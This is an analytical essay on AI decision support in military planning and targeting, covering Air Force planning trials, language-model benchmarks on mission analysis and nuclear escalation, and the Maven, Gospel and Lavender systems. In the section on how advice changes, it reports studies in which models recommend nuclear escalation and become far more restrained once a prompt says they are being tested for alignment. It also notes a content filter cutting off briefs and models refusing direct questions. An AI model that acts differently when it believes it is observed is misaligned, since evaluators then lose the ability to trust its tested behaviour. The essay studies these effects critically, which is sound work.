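Both accounts can be true, because people also produce many plans that wouldn't work. But software that makes errors at the same rate as people and produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those 300 would be unusable, and at 90%, 30 would be. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager would read only the first few. The validity of the top suggestions therefore matters most,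 but the Air Force's published results don't give it.

If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan properly, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than people spent writing three of their own. The software still saves time if the officer can stop at the first sound plan, but then the other nine add little.

The remark about one algorithm is a projection, since nobody reran the trial with the change. It does show that a single fault caused at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. Engineers can therefore remove many errors at once, but a commander may find that the tool's plans all fail for the same reason. For example, if the software assumed clear skies in all ten alternatives, having ten would offer little protection against cloud.

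### The 97% result

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams in DASH-3 worked with American, Canadian and British operators on full courses of action, covering routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

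This comparison is between the best of seven tools and typical human performance, and choosing the best tool after scoring tends to overstate its validity. If all seven tools had a true validity of 90% and judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool got 29 or 30 right, a score of 97% or more. Luck can't explain the whole gap, because a tool that was right 48% of the time would almost never get 29 out of 30. But without the other six scores, nobody outside the trial can tell how well a typical tool did. The Air Force could have compared the best tool with the best crew, or chosen the best tool on one set of problems and scored it again on another.

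The Air Force also has not published the number of plans behind the 97% figure, so the margin of error is unknown. Nor has it published the scoring rules, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Officers who have spent two weeks helping developers improve a tool may score it generously.

The simulated combat didn't fully include weather. Operators added it by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield or a delay, a practice called white carding. Neither of those examples would expose the choice of an infrared weapon that can't see through cloud, which was the error General Claude had described after DASH-2. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence about the kind of mistake found in the previous trial. Ohlund acknowledged that weather matters in operations and said the Air Force intended to include it in later models. He also said the organisers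 watched for hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a language model) and saw none.

DASH-2 included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. If DASH-3's human crews had the same difficulty, their 48% score was partly due to unfamiliarity with the equipment, and training could raise it. But if crews in real operations also lack that training, software that supplies the knowledge would help them.

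First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that the software drafts plans for officers to finish. Her description is compatible with 97% viability if "viable" means only that a plan could work, since a workable plan can still be a poor choice. The published percentages describe the software's plans before anyone has edited or rejected them, so they do not show whether officers would catch the remaining 3%. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that officers would.

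### The case for more options

The Air Force's main argument for speed is that it gives a commander more choice. Ohlund's example is a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, intelligence or attacks on air defences. Software can work out many of these combinations, so the commander can keep several options open while the situation changes. A staff that needs 16 minutes to produce three plans may have to start again when one airfield closes.

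Software can also suggest options people would have overlooked. Mucheberger said that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Such a suggestion could be more useful than hundreds of variations on a plan the officer already had.

This is a good argument for variety, but the published counts measure only how many solutions the software produced. Three hundred solutions to one problem may be largely the same strike with a different tanker or a slightly different route. A better measure would be how many workable options the software found that the crew had missed, and how often those included waiting or not striking at all. The Maven demonstration ranked only ways to strike, and producing that list faster would not add any alternatives to striking.

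A headquarters also has to decide whether to use the time it saves to weigh each decision for longer, as the argument about choice assumes, or to make more decisions. In the clearest example from the 2026 trials, the time was used to make more decisions.

### The 2026 trials

In the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, the Air Force linked tools for the three tasks it had tested separately. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked weapons for each action, and the third added the supporting forces. The Air Force Research Laboratory had written software to pass data between the tools, so each could come from a different company.

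Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This gain is much smaller than 400 times, but it is more informative because it includes the people using the tool. It is also one officer's estimate, and the team had gained a week's practice in between.

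Linking the tools makes high accuracy at each step more important. If three steps are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrects, the whole chain is right 73% of the time (0.9³). At 97% per step, it is right 91% of the time. Battle managers acted as evaluators during MASH, looking for faults in the software's logic, so they may have stopped some errors from carrying through. In July 2026 Ohlund said analysis was still under way and reported only "initial trends" towards faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

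The next DASH took place that month. Its tools had to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action quickly, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a Space Force member led the crew and that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. Software measured each run as it happened, so the Air Force has performance data, but its account includes no figures for speed or validity.

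Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems resemble war more than matching a weapon to a target does, but are harder to score. Researchers who test language models on military planning already have this scoring problem.

### Language models and mission analysis

Before proposing courses of action, a military staff works out what the problem is, a stage called mission analysis. It identifies its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and restates the mission in one sentence. An error at this stage affects every plan that follows. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis. For each of ten invented crises, a model received ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs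 against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts.

Important items carry more weight, and certain mistakes cost points:

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of listed mistakes made) / total weight of requirements

A critically important requirement is worth 9 points, and a critical mistake deducts 9. If a scenario's requirements are worth 140 points in total, a brief that earns 80 of them but makes two critical mistakes scores (80 − 18) / 140, or 0.44. Without the mistakes, it would have scored 0.57.

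The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. On average, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner had to infer. The models did particularly badly at identifying what the commander still needed to find out (31%) and which decisions lay ahead (38%). They also made about four of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating a tentative judgement as fact.

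About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to notice because no sentence in the brief is wrong. A similar failure occurred in DASH-2, where a plan involving an infrared weapon looked reasonable but left out the weather.

Another, more visible failure occurred when the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another, mid-sentence and without explanation. Staff who relied on such a tool could lose it during the kind of crisis they had bought it for.

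Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have people write briefs for comparison, so 62% could be better or worse than an ordinary staff would manage. People scored 48% in DASH-3, so an ordinary staff might not get everything right.

### How often models escalate

The stakes are higher when software recommends what a government should do in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

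Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played against itself. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 12, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

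GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. That is worrying in a tool for crises, which often have deadlines. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. The study gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

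Other tests have found almost no escalation. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical scenarios could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions. Losses still made them more willing to take risks than gains did. The test designs differ too much for one escalation rate to be meaningful for language models in general. For example, a model making a single decision may have the moderate option of matching its opponent, while two models that respond to each other for 20 turns can escalate a long way in small steps.

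Concern about escalation became prominent with two 2024 studies of models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and three other models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed when the scenario was altered. Newer models are still sensitive to such changes.

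### When the advice changes

Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed on 43% of the crisis questions. Even a model that gave its most common answer 84.5% of the time on every question would give five identical answers on only about 43% of them (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). More seriously, 24% of the questions produced both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same question and bring their commander opposite advice without knowing that their answers differed.

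Repeating a question would take little effort and reveal some of this instability. But a stable answer can still be a bad one. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in crises, and it also selected nuclear use most often.

The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Across all models, the nuclear-option rate was 31% when that country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this variation may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. However, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that earlier models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The two tests used different models and options, so officials can't assume that a tendency found in one test will appear in another.

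A sentence in the prompt can change a model's willingness to start a war even if it adds no facts about the crisis. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war in 32 versions of a scenario, which combined high or low chances of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half the prompts began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and willingness fell for every model.

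The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mainly because the chance of success and domestic support mattered less, with no clear overall increase in the weight on civilian deaths. Chupilkin stresses that this doesn't show deception. With or without deception, a model that looks restrained in an obvious safety test may give a defence ministry different advice in a headquarters.

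*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a similar effect of language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. The game was deliberately amoral. Launching always won and the prompt didn't mention civilians, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in practice.

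Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from this sensitivity. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users without technical training can make such changes for free.

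The test showed that escalation isn't a fixed property of a model, and such simple measures are clearly worth trying. But if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, an officer who unknowingly writes a more aggressive prompt may increase it. The test also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well.

### What a simulated crisis can establish

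Simulations are most useful for comparisons. When Chupilkin adds one sentence and changes nothing else, that sentence must cause any consistent difference in the results. A simulation can also disprove a general claim that a model is safe, because a single recommendation to use nuclear weapons shows that the model will sometimes make one.

The rates are much harder to apply to a real crisis. Researchers usually give the model a fixed list of actions, while an adviser can suggest a private message, a conditional offer or waiting for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. On the arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. Without that option, some of those answers would have been recorded as refusals to cooperate.

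A model's real users would also question its advice, add classified information and discuss the result with others. Their opponent would be a government, with its own fears and mistakes, rather than another language model. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system as people will use it, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

These rates could be too high or too low. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, simulations will make it look safer than it is. But games can also make nuclear use seem harmless. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that looks reckless in a game could therefore refuse to help in a real crisis.

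### Why expert agreement is not enough

Because nobody can run a real crisis twice, evaluators often ask whether experts agree with a plan. But experts don't always agree with one another. In MA-Bench, four qualified planners graded a sample of the items, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

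A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the planners would agree on half the items by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means that two of them typically agreed on 71% of the items. They were grading single yes-or-no items, and would probably agree less about a whole plan.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accepted the model that graded the briefs partly because its grades matched the expert majority at least as well as the experts' grades matched each other. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the model grades as a planner would, but it can't show that a brief with a high grade leads to a successful operation.

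Experts trained in the same doctrine may share its blind spots. An enemy can study that doctrine, so a plan that every expert approves may be the one the enemy expects, and an unusual plan may be sound even if experts dislike it. Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts, which is a good reason for caution, but the experiment couldn't show whose choices would have ended the crisis on better terms.

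Expert review works better for finding definite faults. A specialist can reject the use of an infrared weapon in heavy cloud without having to predict how the war will end. Legal checks can also be fairly concrete. For *WARBENCH* (2026), three specialists in military law turned broad principles into checklists, which a language model then used to grade courses of action. Such a checklist can show whether a plan weighs the expected military advantage against harm to civilians, but not whether its estimate of that harm is correct.

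*IFPV* (2026) warns that when language models check plans without a detailed simulation, they may judge only whether the text sounds plausible. It proposes running the plan in a high-fidelity simulation and measuring what happens. This is a stricter test, but a simulation contains only what its designers put into it. If they left out cloud, for example, it would not show that cloud can make an infrared weapon ineffective.

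In a more convincing trial, experienced officers would play the enemy and respond freely to each plan, and judges would score the results without knowing whether software or a human staff had written the plan. But the tools in DASH-2 produced ten plans in eight seconds, and playing out one plan against a live opponent could take a day, so the Air Force could test only a tiny fraction of the plans its software proposes.

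## The record of systems in use: Maven, Gospel and Lavender

Armies already use recommender systems in war, where the enemy responds freely but nobody can observe how the same battle would have gone without the software. The public record of Maven and of two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, therefore consists of exercises, official statements, casualty counts and accounts from people who worked with the systems.

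### From labels on a video to a list of targets

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were filming more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about the project, gives the example of five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Maven's initial task was narrow. It suggested labels for objects in a video to the analysts watching it.

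Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, wanted a map on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. Google was the early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Cukor took the idea to Palantir. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps then developed the targeting software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in 2020 when a program scanned satellite pictures, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target, prompted soldiers to confirm it and, once they had, sent a message to a rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the Corps' first test, in August 2020, did not go particularly well.

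The war in Ukraine turned Maven from an experiment into an operational tool. From 2022, a US targeting cell in Europe searched for Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a term meant to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. According to Manson, the Ukrainians sometimes moved to strike only seconds after the Americans found something. The early models performed poorly with snow and tanks, so the team had companies retrain them overnight.

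The current Maven Smart System gives users different suggestions depending on their job. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that analysts confirm or correct the labels that computer vision puts on live video, while targeting staff see the ranked strike options shown in Stanley's demonstration. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

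### The language models inside Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model functions as of spring 2026. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants that draw on military data, and build their own functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections.

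Accounts differ on how large a part Claude plays in choosing targets. Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Claude semi-autonomously ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Manson says that language models don't find targets in imagery but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. Both could be true if computer vision finds the objects and Claude ranks them. An officer would then receive targets already ranked, each with a legal justification. That justification could make the officer slightly more likely to agree, as with the one-sentence explanations in the Mars landing experiment.

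Published figures on Claude's contribution measure speed. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain, but it cites an anonymous official in Manson's book, so this is probably the same estimate. Manson also warns that people are losing the ability to cross-check the process because it has become so fast.

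Claude's place in Maven became uncertain during 2026. Anthropic refused contract language allowing "any lawful use" of its model, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and CSIS could not yet tell which model would replace Claude if it were removed. Models differed greatly in the crisis simulations, so a headquarters that changes models would need to retest its tools.

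### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Maven's supporters most often cite the finding that 20 people could do targeting work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She concluded that the Corps, with roughly 20 people in its own cell, had shown it could match the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history.

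The saving would be very large even if the figure were far too favourable, since a cell of 100 people would still be only a twentieth of the 2003 staff. It is also plausible, because much of the old work consisted of moving information between systems that couldn't exchange it. Cukor estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

But the comparison is between exercises and a war. In Scarlet Dragon, units progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell dealt with an enemy who was hiding and shooting back. Probasco left out details of how the system works because the military was still using it, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely the two cells' performance matched. Later versions of the finding are less cautious. The 2024 study described the Corps as having "an ability to match" the earlier cell,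 whereas Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote two years later that 20 soldiers in 2022 "accomplished" work that had required 2,000.

The figure measures how many people the work takes and leaves out accuracy. It would be the same whether the cell of 20 chose as many wrong targets as the old cell or none. Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get two hours. Much of that time would go on copying and searching, but some could be spent questioning the decision.

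Some of the labour has also moved elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and their engineers are not counted among the 20. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer vision models, planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling.

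The exercises did improve the software. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it across different conditions. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so they could regularly find such faults before the next exercise.

### Tempo and saved aircraft in the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a later total of 13,500 strikes and states that Maven supported almost all of them.

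Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said in March that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans always make the final decision. Maven probably contributed to the tempo, because a headquarters would need a very large staff to pass 1,000 targets a day by hand between eight or nine systems.

The tenfold figure can't be credited to software alone, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets planners prepared before the war. After the first day, the average fell to roughly 550 strikes a day for the next nine days. Many of the first day's targets may have been fixed sites that planners had listed in advance, which would help explain the fall, although other causes are possible.

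Tempo figures also include strikes on the wrong building as targets hit, and at a constant error rate, the number of mistakes rises in proportion to the number of strikes. On the campaign's first day, a US missile hit a school in Minab.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May 2026 that his command had data indicating that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, explains that the tool takes top secret intelligence about Iranian threats, converts it to a lower classification and sends it to crews. This used to take staff 20 to 30 minutes, and the tool does it in two or three seconds.

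This is the most persuasive of the three claims in one respect, because a warning that arrives half an hour late is often useless, and a crew that receives a false one may lose only some time and fuel. But the tool doesn't nominate targets, and nothing in Conley's account connects it with Maven. Its success is evidence that AI can deliver information quickly to someone who needs it. To count the aircraft saved, Conley's staff also had to estimate how many Iran would have shot down without the warnings, and he did not tell the hearing how they did this.

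### How often Maven recognises an object

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still quoting these figures in March 2026, but they describe models that are at least two years old.

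The models' accuracy had always depended heavily on where they were used. According to Manson's book, the first generation recognised fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. Later models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

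A model that performs worse than an analyst can still help the analyst. If the 2024 figures mean the share of real objects found, and if the two miss objects independently, an analyst working with Maven would find about 94% of them (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). In practice the gain would be smaller, because cloud that hides a vehicle from the software also hides it from a person. Combining their detections would also combine their false alarms, which the published rates do not include.

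Newer official claims are more favourable but less precise. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page, says Maven's models have improved "to meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. It gives no rates, conditions or object types. The agency's director also said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*, but this measures volume. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any rates to replace those of 2024.

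The claim of human-level performance is believable for some tasks, given how much computer vision has improved since 2017. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, considers the technology mature and blames institutions for using it too little. But she distinguishes between analysis, for which it is often enough to know that an object is a tank, and targeting, which may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Targeting needs detailed labels that become outdated as the enemy modifies and disguises its equipment. A single accuracy figure would not show how performance differs between the two tasks.

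Even a correct detection can lead to the wrong strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

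If Barakat's account is right, an accuracy test would still count Maven's detection as correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. The mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. Without Maven, they might have gone unnoticed.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Shabibi's article, a joint project of The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, also attempts the only public before-and-after comparison of Maven. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that local reports and other sources attribute to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

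| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death rate per strike.

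The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference could easily arise by chance even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The figures also don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, and Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence of reduced harm or better accuracy.

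The main rival explanation for the rise is that the rules changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. According to The Intercept (2019), Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and says other factors contributed to the rise.

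The dates could help separate the two explanations. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. If the rules were the main cause, strikes should have started rising in spring 2017. If Maven was, the rise should have begun that December or later. Monthly counts would test this better than two-year totals, although new rules and new software both take time to have an effect.

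Figures from later years support the policy explanation, at least for the number of strikes. Common Dreams reports that Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, using US military data, counted 63 strikes in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years in office. Maven was improving and spreading through the US military over that time, so if it raised the number of strikes by itself, the count should not have fallen so far. The two causes could also work together, since software that finds more targets matters most when the rules allow commanders to strike them.

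New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces carry out strikes in Somalia, so the broad criteria behind Airwars' casualty records may attribute some of the others' strikes to the United States. Narrower criteria could miss covert American strikes. The choice of criteria considerably affects the totals. The study's two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 for the whole period since 2007. The study therefore appears to count some incidents that Airwars excludes from its main estimate.

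US figures are far lower. The military has confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. In March 2019 its Africa Command said that none of its air strikes had killed or injured any civilian, according to *Pentagon Denies Causing Civilian Casualties in Air Strikes Over Somalia* (2019). Later that year it admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed two. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a secret investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigation still found that the strike had complied with the rules. The command has since opened a new one. No public evidence connects Maven with this strike, but the case is a good reason not to treat the official count as complete.

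The November 2026 article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

### Gospel and the supply of targets

Israel's Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses the system. In a November 2023 statement, it described Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly by extracting intelligence automatically, and said it aimed for the system's recommendations to match a human analyst's identifications completely.

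The best evidence of the Gospel's effect on speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. He told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which Israel attacked. The Guardian's *'The Gospel': how Israel uses AI to select bombing targets in Gaza* (2023) notes that Israel reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 51 days of the 2014 war, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or little more than 100 a day.

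Like the tempo in Iran, these figures reflect other changes as well as software. The 2023 war followed the Hamas attack of 7 October and had much broader aims than the 2014 war. But the supply of targets can also affect how a war is fought, because an air force that runs out after a few days has to stop or look for more. Gospel reduced that constraint. *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), by Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quoted current and former intelligence officials who said the system had enabled the military to strike on a much larger scale. One former officer thought it rewarded quantity over quality.

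### Lavender and the 20-second check

Abraham's second investigation, *'Lavender'* (2024), drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from the data of known militants and looked for similar features in others. At its peak, it had flagged as many as 37,000 people.

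The officers said that total kept changing as their superiors raised or lowered the score at which someone counted as a militant. Some of the training data described employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry whom the officers did not regard as fighters. A model trained on such examples would tend to flag civil defence workers and police. The officers also described mistakes involving militants' relatives, people with the same names as militants, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

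The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, which gave the claimed error rate of 10%. The military then approved general use of Lavender's lists. If the sample had 300 people, the error rate was probably between about 7% and 13%, which would mean that between 2,500 and 5,000 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged.

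A random sample is much better evidence than SKYNET's seven couriers. But the staff presumably checked people against intelligence the military already held, so they could have repeated any mistakes in it. They also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which has civilian employees, not participation in fighting. An error rate measured at one threshold would not apply after commanders lowered the threshold.

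Once the lists were approved, one officer told Abraham, he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, ten officers could get through all 37,000 names in less than three eight-hour days. The check would catch only errors in which the person flagged was a woman. If those made up one in ten of the errors, it would raise the share of correct identifications only from 90% to 91%.

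The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. Another tool signalled when the person had gone home, and the military often bombed the house at night. Human policy would have caused most of this harm even if every name on the list had been correct. If a name was wrong, a strike could kill everyone in a house with no militant in it.

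The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it was allowed to attack. It also said its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected harm to civilians before every strike.

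Part of this dispute is about the word "database", because a database can hold a score for each person. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, a senior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that started with known members of an armed group and used machine learning to find others like them. The officer said that people still made the decisions. The talk makes the military's denial hard to accept as it stands, but it doesn't establish how the military used the tool after October 2023.

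The more important disagreement is whether analysts examined each person properly. Officers could have spent only 20 seconds on each check even if the rules required an independent one. The six officers had first-hand knowledge and little obvious reason to invent a story that implicated them, and their accounts agreed on the main points. But they were anonymous, were not a random sample of Lavender's users, and mostly described the early weeks of the war. The 37,000 figure is also the number of people flagged, and no public record shows how many of them Israel attacked.

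### The missing comparison

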